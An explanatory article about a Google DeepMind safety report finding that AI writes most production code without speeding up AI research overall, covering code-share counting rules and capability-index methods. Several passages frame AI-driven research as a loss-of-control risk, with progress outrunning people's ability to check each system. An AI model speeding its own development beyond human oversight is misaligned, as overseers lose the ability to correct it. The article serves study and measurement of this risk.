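# Google DeepMind's October 2026 finding that AI writes most of its code but has not sped up its research

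## What did Google release and report in October 2026?

On 13 October 2026, Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the general public. It is a large AI model in the Gemini family, developed by the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google published a long safety report with the model, and a few pages of it examine whether AI has begun to speed up Google's own AI development. Google concluded that AI has not significantly sped up the work as a whole, even though AI programs now write most of the code that runs in its live systems. In the same week, Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that Gemini models had started to help build their successors.

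Experts disagree about where the use of AI in AI research will lead, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on a workshop it held in July 2025. Some observers take AI's growing part in research at leading companies as evidence that full automation is coming, possibly with a rapid rise in what AI can do and a loss of people's ability to understand and control it. Others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Google's conclusion is directly relevant to this disagreement because Google is one of the few companies where a speed-up would show early.

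### The release, step by step

Google released Argon in two stages. Its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), announced the model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon*, which described it as "rolling out soon". Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported that the only people outside Google who could use it at that point were members of the Fairwind Program, a scheme for those who defend computer systems against attack. Google had started the scheme on 3 September with a smaller model, and more than 650 organisations had joined by the end of the month. The company was still strengthening its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons development. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon.

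Google then made the model generally available on 13 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers in a second post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*. In Google's search engine, only paying subscribers got access, according to *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). Two hours after the release post, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google published the safety report with the general release, though the report's cover gives the month and not the day.

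Google's two posts show that Argon had a limited release on 30 September and a general release on 13 October. Later accounts do not always agree on the date. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists Argon as a release of 13 October, whereas Riley says the rollout began on 30 September.

Brin's remarks came a day after the general release. He made them in a roundtable discussion of Argon's development that Google shared on Wednesday 14 October, according to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声* (2026), another Chinese summary, dates the article to 15 October.

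### The safety report and its two findings

Google assesses its strongest models under its own rules, the Frontier Safety Framework. It issued the first version in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers an earlier model. The rules are based on critical capability levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm if Google added no safeguards. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* also includes tracked capability levels (TCLs), and Google now tests models against both.

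Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the Argon safety report for short, opens with an executive summary and an account of the protections around the model, from its training to the monitoring of accounts after launch. Most of the report covers severe risks. One group of chapters covers misuse by people: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the harmful manipulation of others. Another chapter covers loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. That chapter includes Google's assessment of what Argon means for AI research, on pages 74 to 78.

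In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google had listed machine-learning research and development as a separate risk domain, alongside weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Google now places it under loss of control, which fits the concern behind the assessment that if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, progress could become too fast for people to check each new system before the next one arrived. IT之家 mentions earlier warnings from AI researchers that people might gradually lose control of technology that improves itself quickly.

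The assessment describes the threat and reports two findings. The finding on the pace of research is headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the one on automation is headed "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved". End-to-end acceleration means faster AI progress as a whole, from the first idea to the finished model, rather than faster completion of a single step. The word "significant" allows for a small speed-up, and how small depends on how Google DeepMind measured the pace.

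According to a passage from the Argon safety report relayed by 凤凰网, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) now write most of the production code, which is the code that runs in live systems. They also fix bugs, but a person must review each change before it goes in. Google calls these agents assistants that greatly raise efficiency. So the company accepts that AI makes parts of the work much more efficient, but denies that the work as a whole has become significantly faster.

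According to 凤凰网, Brin claims that AI development inside Google is accelerating, that Gemini models already help build their successors, and that the company has started on the path of recursive self-improvement.

The Argon safety report's chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation include sections on safety testing by independent outsiders, but its assessment of AI research has no such section. Google ran this assessment on its own work with its own data, so readers have to examine the method to judge how much weight the findings can carry.

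### A faster task, a faster worker, a faster field

AI research and development is all the work that goes into making better AI models. It includes ideas, code, experiments, training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and the analysis of results. AI can change this work at several levels, and much of the confusion about Google's findings comes from mixing up these levels.

House-building in a small town shows the difference. A nail gun automates one task, driving nails. A carpenter who has one is faster, and may put up a wooden frame in three days instead of five. But families may move in on almost the same day as before, because the concrete still needs time to harden, the electrician is still busy until March, and the building inspector still comes once a fortnight. The carpenter may spend the saved time waiting for the next foundation. Measuring whether the town's house-building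 has sped up therefore requires counting finished houses per year rather than nails.

*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a news summary of the company's release post, gives some of the figures Google has published at the level of individual workers. Software engineers who used Argon in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, increased their "agentic code submissions" by more than 35%, and rollbacks, in which engineers withdraw a change after it has gone in, fell by nearly a third. The increase covers only changes made with agents, and some of these could have replaced work the engineers would otherwise have done by hand, so it does not mean that they did 35% more work overall. The fall in rollbacks is a better sign because it suggests that the extra changes were not simply worse ones.

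According to the same summary, the team behind Google's Chrome browser used Argon to separate the core handling of web pages from a folder of about 6 million lines of old code, completing months of work in weeks. This gain on a single project doesn't measure how fast Google makes better AI models. All these gains are compatible with the finding that AI has not sped up Google DeepMind's research.

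### Agents and benchmarks

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal (a window for typing commands). It reads files, makes a change, runs a test and uses the result to choose its next step. An ordinary chatbot answers a question and then waits for the user's next message.

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes one such run at Google. Argon worked unattended overnight for 11 hours on the company's Agent Development Kit, open-source software of roughly 205,000 lines in nearly 800 files. It had to find and fix causes of slowness that span several files, which is hard because a program often slows down far from the code responsible. Engineers reviewed the results, accepting two optimisations and rejecting four. The accepted changes cut the time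 the software needs to prepare a long session by about 40% and made its first load 21% faster.

The run closely fits Google's finding on automation. An agent did a night's skilled work without supervision, but people chose the problem, wrote the instructions, and rejected most of what they reviewed. Google picked the run and published it as a launch-day demonstration, so it cannot show how often such runs succeed.

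A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. The DeepSWE benchmark consists of long software-engineering tasks. Riley reported that Google built Argon for work of that length and raised the limit on a single output to 1 million tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. The limit for earlier Gemini models was 64,000. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do on the chosen tasks and do not directly measure how much faster a laboratory works with the model, although Google DeepMind used an index built from such scores to judge the pace of progress.

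### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. 凤凰网 compares it to a flywheel, with each model speeding up the development of the next. People disagree about how much human work the process can still include. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines full RSI strictly, as AI being able to repeatedly help build ever more powerful successors "with minimal human guidance". Axios wrote in August 2026 that the industry had not met that standard, since people still chose the research goals.

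Under a looser definition, a company has entered the process once its models do useful work on their successors. Google plausibly meets that condition, given how much code its agents write. Neither definition requires a particular speed, and a model can contribute to its successor without shortening the time between generations.

### Where Argon stood among its rivals

Argon was among the leading models, so the absence of a speed-up at Google is some evidence of what leading AI can do for research. In results that Google published in September, Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, against 74.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap was wider on AutomationBench, a test of complete business tasks, where Argon scored 51.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 42.5%. Riley cites a count by the news site VentureBeat that Argon led outright on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in Google's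 charts. Opus 5.5 kept the lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Astra kept it on FrontierSWE v2, another software engineering test.

Companies choose which benchmarks to publish, so outside tests deserve more weight. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by a machine-run news site, examined the table that Google published with the general release. Argon led on 13 of 19 rows, tied on one and trailed on five, and Google had run Argon's test itself for ten of the rows. The audit found outside support for one headline claim, that Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which measures performance in fields such as finance, law and coding. Argon led there by 1.9 points over a model that Google had left out of its table.

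The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis rated Argon less favorably. Its composite score for general ability put Argon several points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Cross, 2026, *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push*). Argon was thus one of the strongest public models in mid-October, but whether it ranked first depended on the test.

By 18 November, Google had followed the model in its October safety report with three more members of the Gemini 4 family, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Faisal describes the pace as a sharp change from the company's earlier, slower rhythm. The four models, released within five weeks, are variants within one generation that differ in how they trade speed against depth, so they do not represent four generations of progress. As of December 2026, Neon is Google's latest public model.

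## What does the figure of 75% of code count?

AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to a figure credited to the Argon safety report. A figure like this depends on whether the unit is lines, characters or whole changes, whether the count covers only new code or everything already in the codebase, whose code it includes, and which tools qualify as AI. A count of AI-written code may include both half-typed lines that an editor finished and whole files that an agent wrote.

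The 75% figure has circulated without a unit or a list of the tools it covers. It refers only to Google DeepMind code that runs in live systems. That restriction matters for a finding about research because researchers also write code that never goes into a live system, such as a script that tests one idea and is deleted the next day. AI may write a larger or smaller share of that code.

The wording of the passage on coding is uncertain because two Chinese summaries of the English original differ. 凤凰网 says agents already write most of the production code, whereas IT之家 says they can take on most of it. The difference may come from translation, but it matters because a percentage would have to rest on a measured share of the work, not on agents' ability to do it.

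Google had already announced in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of new code across the whole company and that its developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Google did not define the measure. The company could be counting lines, accepted suggestions, commits (saved sets of edits), pull requests (changes proposed for review) or merged changes (those added to the shared code), as Particle News pointed out in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The October figure of "more than 75%" for Google DeepMind may come from a separate count, or it may restate the company-wide number for one division. It is also only a minimum, so the actual share could be much higher.

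### The same week under different rules

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose AI has written 50,000 lines of a codebase of 1 million, and a team then merges 20 pull requests in a week, adding 10,000 lines.

- Agents produced two of the pull requests alone, starting from a bug report and working until a person reviewed the result. These contain 600 lines.
- In eight, an engineer directed an agent step by step and touched up the code. The agents wrote 6,000 lines and the engineers 400.
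- In six, engineers typed the code in an editor that suggests completions. Accepted suggestions make up 900 of the 1,800 lines.
- Engineers wrote the other four, 1,200 lines in all, without AI.

| Counting rule | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any AI-written code | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| New lines from any AI tool | 7,500 of 10,000 | 75% |
| New lines from agents, leaving out completions | 6,600 of 10,000 | 66% |
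| Pull requests in which agents wrote most of the code | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Pull requests that agents produced alone | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| All lines in the codebase, old and new | 57,500 of 1,010,000 | about 6% |

Every row describes the same work, and a company could honestly publish any of them as the part that AI does.

Another weakness of counting lines is that one large, mechanical job can dominate the total. If an agent under an engineer's direction also renamed a function throughout the codebase that week, rewriting 30,000 lines, the share of new lines written by AI would rise from 75% to about 94%, even though the engineers did the rest of their work as before. The share of pull requests with any AI-written code would rise only from 80% to 81%. Google does use AI for similar large jobs. The Decoder reported that agents and developers together finished a complex code migration, which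 moves existing code to a new system or format, six times faster than a year earlier. If Google counts lines, a few such migrations could account for a good part of the rise in its figure.

### Pull requests from autonomous agents

The reported share of pull requests that autonomous agents produce is far smaller than 75%. It rose from 7.5% in April 2026 to 11.9% in September.

These numbers and the 75% can both be true. When an engineer tells an agent what to build, reads the result, asks for corrections and then submits the change, the agent has written the code but the pull request is the engineer's. That change would add to a count of AI-written lines but not to a count of autonomous pull requests.

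Most of Google's code probably still comes from a person working with an AI tool that produces most of the text, assuming that both figures cover the same body of code and that the 75% is a share of lines. If autonomous pull requests were as long as the others on average, they would contain 11.9% of the code, or about a sixth of what AI wrote. For autonomous agents to have written the whole 75%, their pull requests would have to be about 22 times as long as the rest on average (three times 88.1, divided by 11.9). A few giant migrations might be that long, but it is an implausible average.

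Autonomous agents produced 11.9% of pull requests. The remaining 88.1% includes those written entirely by hand, so it is not the share of agent-written changes that needed human instruction. In the invented week above, the remainder is 90%, but people directed eight of the ten pull requests in which agents wrote most of the code, so the share of agent-written changes that needed instruction is 80%. The 11.9% alone is not enough to work out the real share at Google.

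Measuring that proportion would require a record of how often people step in while an agent works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports one such measure for the company's research staff. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. This figure has no direct bearing on Google's agents, but its denominator is the right one because it includes only work that agents did.

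### The part that people still do

People still review each change before it goes into the codebase. Google's executives said engineers were shifting from writing code by hand to system design, safety review and final approval of what agents produce, according to Particle News' *Google says AI now writes 75% of new code*.

None of those activities adds a line of code. An engineer who spends the morning deciding how two systems should exchange data and the afternoon reading 2,000 lines written by an agent adds nothing to the human share of the code. That share, now a quarter, is therefore a poor measure of how much work people still do. It could shrink to 5% while people remained as busy and as necessary as before.

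Argon's overnight run on the Agent Development Kit drew on work that people had already done. Besides prompts, Weale and colleagues gave the agent rule files, which are standing written instructions on how to work in that codebase. The software also came with nearly 17,000 unit tests, small automatic checks that show whether a change has broken something. After the run, people rejected four of Argon's optimisations. A count of merged code would leave those four out, but a count of all AI-generated code would include them and give a higher share, even though nobody used them.

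### From a quarter to three quarters

Google has published company-wide figures since 2024. According to The Decoder, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025, and 75% in April 2026. The first 25-point rise took about a year and the second about half a year. The October 2026 figure covers only Google DeepMind, so it does not continue this series.

Because Google has not defined the measure, outsiders cannot check whether it has counted code the same way throughout. The tools have changed. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that the company was moving to "agentic workflows", in which AI systems act with growing independence. Accepting a suggested line and handing over a whole task may both add to the same percentage, so the way engineers work may have changed more than the figure has.

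The percentage of code written by AI also doesn't show how much code is written in total. Suppose that in 2024 an engineer typed 300 lines a day and AI supplied 100, an AI share of 25%. A share of 75% in 2026 could mean that the engineer types 100 lines and AI supplies 300, which leaves the total unchanged. It could also mean that the engineer still types 300 lines and AI supplies 900, which triples the total. Google's percentages fit either case, and even three times as much code would not necessarily produce research results sooner.

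### Doubts about Google's coding tools

Some of the AI-written code at Google DeepMind may not come from Google's models. Google's engineers generally use Gemini, but The Decoder cites a Business Insider report that some Google DeepMind employees may also use Claude Code, the coding agent of Google's rival Anthropic. If the 75% includes code written with Claude Code, it measures how much code AI writes, and only loosely how much Gemini writes. This matters to anyone who takes the figure as a sign that Gemini is building its own successor.

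The Deep Dive's *75% Of Google's New Code Now AI-Generated*, drawing on the same Business Insider report, describes how the arrangement also caused friction inside Google over the quality of the tools and over who could use which, since most of the company had to stay with Gemini-based ones. Bloomberg reported in the same week that Google was trying to unify its separate coding projects, amid concern that Anthropic and others were gaining ground. The Deep Dive interpreted the 75% announcement partly as a rebuttal, meant to show investors and developers that Google already used AI heavily in its own work. Google therefore had a motive to choose a flattering counting rule. That is a reason to want the definition, but it is not evidence that the number is wrong.

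This friction dates from the spring, months before Argon, and Google's models have improved a great deal since. Artificial Analysis gave Argon 53 points on its Intelligence Index on 30 September, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its lighter Flash line, had 30. Artificial Analysis attributed the gain to fewer invented facts and stronger work as an agent. Engineers had better reason to prefer Claude Code in April than in October. But the complaint was about coding in Google's own codebase, which is large and full of tools that no outside test covers, so a general index is weak evidence against it. The drop in rollbacks among engineers who used Argon is more relevant because it comes from their actual work, though Google selected that figure for a launch announcement.

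Argon also used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task on the index, while Astra reached the same overall score with 27,000. Output tokens include a model's working as well as its final answer, so Argon's code is not necessarily longer. But the gap is a reason to be wary of any measure based on volume, because one model can write more than twice as much as another and score the same.

### How other companies count

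Microsoft, Meta and Snap have also reported rising shares of AI-written code, according to Particle News. Comparing their figures with Google's would mean little without knowing that all the companies count AI-written code the same way.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported the use of agents in its own research by how long they ran, and did not publish a share of code. It divided the agents' total running time into eight-hour days and compared the result with the days its research staff worked. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

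The ratio is roughly what OpenAI would get if each researcher kept one agent running around the clock, since 24 hours is three eight-hour working days. Use is uneven, and some researchers run four or more agents at once. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects.

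Running time is also a flawed measure, because an agent that works for six hours without making progress scores better than one that finishes in ten minutes. The share of code written by AI at least measures something the agent made. But OpenAI considers the amount of code easy to gather but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how much of AI research is automated and how this affects the pace of progress and people's ability to oversee the work. The share of code written by AI and the number of agent-workdays measure only the extent of automation.

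## How did Google DeepMind measure the pace of its research?

Google DeepMind judged the pace of its research by how quickly its models improved. It combined each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the General Capability Index (GCI). Over two years, the GCI of successive models rose steadily by about 0.1 points a month. If AI had been speeding up the research, the GCI should have risen faster over time, so Google DeepMind concluded that there had been no significant end-to-end acceleration.

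A capability index reflects the combined results of all the researchers' work. It therefore comes much closer to measuring research output than the share of code written by AI or the number of agent-workdays, which describe how researchers work.

### Why one benchmark cannot show a long trend

Any single benchmark is useful only for a limited time. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, is a recent example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists scores in its model database. Its page *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)* gives 5% for that model, released in June 2025, and its page *Gemini 3 Pro* gives 31% for the model Google released that November. The best score by any model is now 95%. The benchmark barely distinguished between models in mid-2025, and it now has almost no room left to show progress, a condition researchers call saturation.

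A chart of one benchmark can also mislead about speed. Scores tend to stay near zero for a while, climb quickly, and flatten out near the top. Steadily improving models would therefore seem to speed up as they reached the steep part of the curve and stall as they left it.

Once models score near the top of a benchmark, testers move on to a harder one, and a score of 30% on the new test cannot be compared directly with 95% on the old one. Scores also fail to distinguish between models when a test is far too hard or too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives examples of both. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

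### The formula behind a capability index

Ho and colleagues joined the benchmarks together by placing models and tests on the same scale. Chess websites do something similar when they give ratings to puzzles as well as to players. A model far above a benchmark's difficulty should get almost everything right, and a model far below it should get almost nothing. The formula is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

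- score(m, b) is the score that model m should get on benchmark b, between 0 and 1.
- C_m is the capability of model m, the number that the index reports.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α_b is the slope of benchmark b. It sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). It is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

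The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement can take a model from solving few of them to solving most, so the slope is steep. A test that mixes easy and hard questions has a gentler slope. Benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly, as Epoch AI notes, while those with shallow curves can distinguish models over a wider range of ability.

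### An example with two models and two benchmarks

Suppose an older and a newer model both take two invented tests, Basic and Advanced.

| | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73.1% | 18.2% |
| Newer model | 95.3% | 81.8% |

The scale needs a starting point, so let Basic have difficulty 0 and slope 1. The four scores are then just enough to find the four remaining unknowns, which are the capabilities of the two models and the difficulty and slope of Advanced.

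Taking the log-odds of each score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), reverses the formula by undoing the logistic function. For the older model's score on Basic, ln(0.731 / 0.269) is 1, so its capability is 1. The same calculation gives the newer model a capability of 3.

On Advanced, the log-odds are −1.5 for the older model and 1.5 for the newer one. Capability rose by 2 and the log-odds rose by 3, so the slope is 1.5. A model with capability halfway between the two would have log-odds of zero and score 50%, so Advanced has a difficulty of 2.

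Suppose a third model comes out, and nobody tests it on Basic because that test is nearly saturated. It scores 95.3% on Advanced, which corresponds to log-odds of 3. Dividing by the slope of 1.5 gives 2, so the model's capability is 2 above the difficulty of Advanced, or 4. The formula predicts that the model would score 98.2% on Basic.

The three models have capabilities of 1, 3 and 4, so the second improvement was half as large as the first. On Basic alone, the score would have risen by 22 percentage points and then by only 3, and progress would seem to have almost stopped.

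### Fitting the formula to real scores

With real data there are far more scores than unknowns, and no set of values fits them all exactly. Ho and colleagues searched by computer for the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because most models were tested on only some of the benchmarks. Models with scores on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another, so the team left out any model with scores on three or fewer.

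The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A rate of 0.1 points a month is therefore meaningful only when compared with other rates on the same scale. If progress becomes twice as fast on one version of the scale, it becomes twice as fast on all of them.

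When Ho and colleagues plotted the capability of the best models against their release dates, a straight line fitted well. The method does not force this result, because the formula does not use dates or the amount of computing that went into a model. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65.

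### What one number leaves out

A single number can represent skill in mathematics, coding and everything else fairly well because models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension therefore dominates the scores. "Claudiness" is the paper's joking name for the main pattern left once general capability is taken out, in which Anthropic's Claude models are typically strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics for their overall level.

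Google's models have shown roughly the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its general capability predicted, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Those models are older, and Argon's coding scores are much stronger. Still, a point gained on such an index through better image recognition counts the same as one gained through better programming, though only better programming is likely to help much with AI research. Chan and colleagues caution that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has automated real research.

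The choice of benchmarks affects the result too. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight of that material in the fit, even though the questions had not changed. Ho and colleagues suspect that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### Is Google's index the same as Epoch's?

Epoch AI uses this method for its public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks and converts the results to larger, more readable numbers. Google DeepMind paid for the *Rosetta Stone* study, and two of the five authors, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, worked there, but Epoch describes the ECI as its own independent product. Anthropic also has an internal version, which matters for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

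It is unclear whether the GCI uses the same formula. The shared authorship and similar purpose make a closely related formula likely, but scores on the two scales cannot be compared directly. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, at 1.77 on their scale, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google flagship of the same year, is near 0.5 on the GCI. That gap is too large to reflect a difference in quality, so the scales probably have different zero points or units. The GCI's rate of 0.1 points a month, or 1.2 a year, therefore does not mean that Google has advanced twice as fast as the whole frontier, for which Ho and colleagues found a rate of 0.55 units a year.

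Google's index draws on more tests than Epoch's. It covers 123 models and 92 benchmarks, according to figures credited to the Argon safety report. Using more benchmarks makes each model's score less dependent on luck in any one test, provided the tests are not near-copies of one another.

### Two years on a straight line

The reported trend runs from late 2024 to late 2026 and rises 0.1 points a month, or 2.4 points over the 24 months. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 0.5 at the start, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a lighter and cheaper model than Argon, scored about 2.9 near the end. Argon scored about 3.3, above the trend line.

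Google's inference rests on those two years, when AI's share of the company's new code rose from a quarter to three quarters. If this change had made AI research as a whole much faster, capability should have risen more per month in late 2026 than in late 2024. If the pace had doubled halfway through, for example, the line would have risen from 0.5 to 1.7 in the first year and to 4.1 in the second. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Argon are both far below that. The reported scores are therefore evidence against a doubling that began in late 2025, but much weaker evidence against a small or very recent speed-up. Output can also stay steady while the resources used to produce it change.

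Ho and colleagues tested how well an index can reveal a bend of this kind. They simulated the scores of models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled, then had a program fit two straight lines that met at whatever date best fit the data. The program reported an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up together, it detected the change within two to three months. But it raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed, so Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

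Ho and colleagues applied the same procedure to the real history of AI and found a bend in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before the bend and by 0.69 after it, almost twice as fast. The bend came several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They think those models probably explain why progress after September 2024 slightly exceeded the trend up to then. Google's series begins after the April bend, so its straight line suggests that progress did not speed up a second time, though the whole period could still have been fast by earlier standards.

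What models can do may grow very rapidly even when their scores on such an index rise in a straight line. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with time horizons, which measure how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Each step up the index multiplied the time horizon, so a steady rise of 0.55 units a year corresponded to tasks becoming about 7.6 times as long each year, or doubling in length every four to five months. In the Argon safety report, "no acceleration" means that progress has continued at the same pace, which may be very fast.

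### An outside series for Google's models

Epoch's index offers a partial check on Google's line because it includes several of the same models and Google does not compile it. The first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 126 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 1.5 Pro*. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 145, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Argon scores 166.

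From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the score rose by 8 points in five and a half months, or about 1.5 points a month. From Gemini 3 Pro to Argon, it rose by 13 points in ten and a half months, or about 1.2 points a month. The small drop in pace is probably meaningless, because Epoch publishes whole numbers and each score has some error. But there is no sign that the pace increased, which agrees with Google's finding.

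The series also shows that Google's pace can differ from the whole field's. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first among the models Epoch tracked when it came out. Argon brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February, but it tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ranked below Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score in the field therefore rose by more than Google's 13 points between the two releases.

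### Why Argon scored above the line

Argon's 3.3 is about 0.4 points above the line's prediction for late 2026, or about four months of progress at 0.1 points a month. Google DeepMind reportedly attributes the gap to Argon receiving more compute (the computing power used to make it) and more organisational investment, though a reader could take it as the first sign of a speed-up.

Argon's size relative to its predecessors fits this account. Artificial Analysis reported that it was Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months, and scored it 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash on its own index. A large model released after a run of mostly small ones can score above the recent trend even if the speed of research has not changed. Argon does not stand out on the ECI, where the comparison above uses only Google's larger models. If Google had kept improving at the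 rate it did between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it would have reached about 168 by the end of September, slightly more than Argon's 166.

The amount of extra compute required would not be extraordinary either. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is the amount of computation used in training, k is the gain in capability from more of it, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168. Four months of progress at the frontier is about 0.18 units on the capability scale, and e^(0.18 / 0.168) is roughly 3. A model trained with three times the compute expected from the trend would therefore be about four months ahead of it, even with no better algorithms. Because k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between the families, the multiple could be from about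 2.5 to 4.6. The LLaMA models are also much older than Argon, so the calculation shows only that extra compute could plausibly explain a gap of this size.

"Organisational investment" is harder to assess. It could mean more staff, a higher priority for the project or more time spent preparing it, and no formula converts these into points on an index. If Google put more people and machines into Argon, the model would probably be better even if AI tools had made none of those people faster. Extra resources could also account for most of the 0.4 points, and faster research for the rest.

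## Could the measurement have missed a speed-up?

If Google DeepMind's research had run at double speed for a year, the index would almost certainly have shown it. The index could easily have missed a 20% speed-up, or even a 50% speed-up that began in the spring of 2026. How large a speed-up it could miss depends on the error in each score, what else changed at Google over the two years, and how long a new tool takes to affect a finished model.

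### The size of a visible speed-up

Google's index normally rises by 0.1 points a month, or 0.6 points in six months. If research ran 50% faster for six months, the index would rise by 0.9 points instead, putting the newest model 0.3 points above the previous trend. The table gives the same calculation for other hypothetical cases.

| Increase in pace | Extra points after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
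|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Argon scored about 0.4 points above the line, which is the gap a 50% faster pace would produce in eight months. Training with roughly three times the expected compute could produce the same gap without any speed-up in research, so the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

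The result could also be partly luck. Epoch AI publishes a margin of error for each model on its own index, about 3 points either way for recent leading models. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 162.5, with a range from 159.3 to 165.8. Google's larger models have gained between 1.2 and 1.5 points a month on that index, so 3 points is at least two months of progress. If Google's index were equally precise, its margin would be 0.2 points or more. Google uses over twice as many benchmarks as Epoch, which probably makes its margin somewhat smaller, but models also differ for reasons unrelated to measurement, such as their size.

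Suppose models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Without a speed-up, about one model in 15 would then score at least 0.3 points above the line, so one such model in two years of frequent releases would not be surprising. If the faster pace continued for a year, the gap would grow to 0.6 points, which would happen by chance less than one time in 700. Several models above the line would also be better evidence than one, though the four Gemini 4 models count for less than four independent results because they probably share much of their data and methods.

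The same problem arose with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. On Anthropic's internal index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single data point should barely change the best estimate of a trend. Anthropic had also been behind on the index and might only have caught up, and the model's price was about five times higher, which suggested an unusually large training run. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend.

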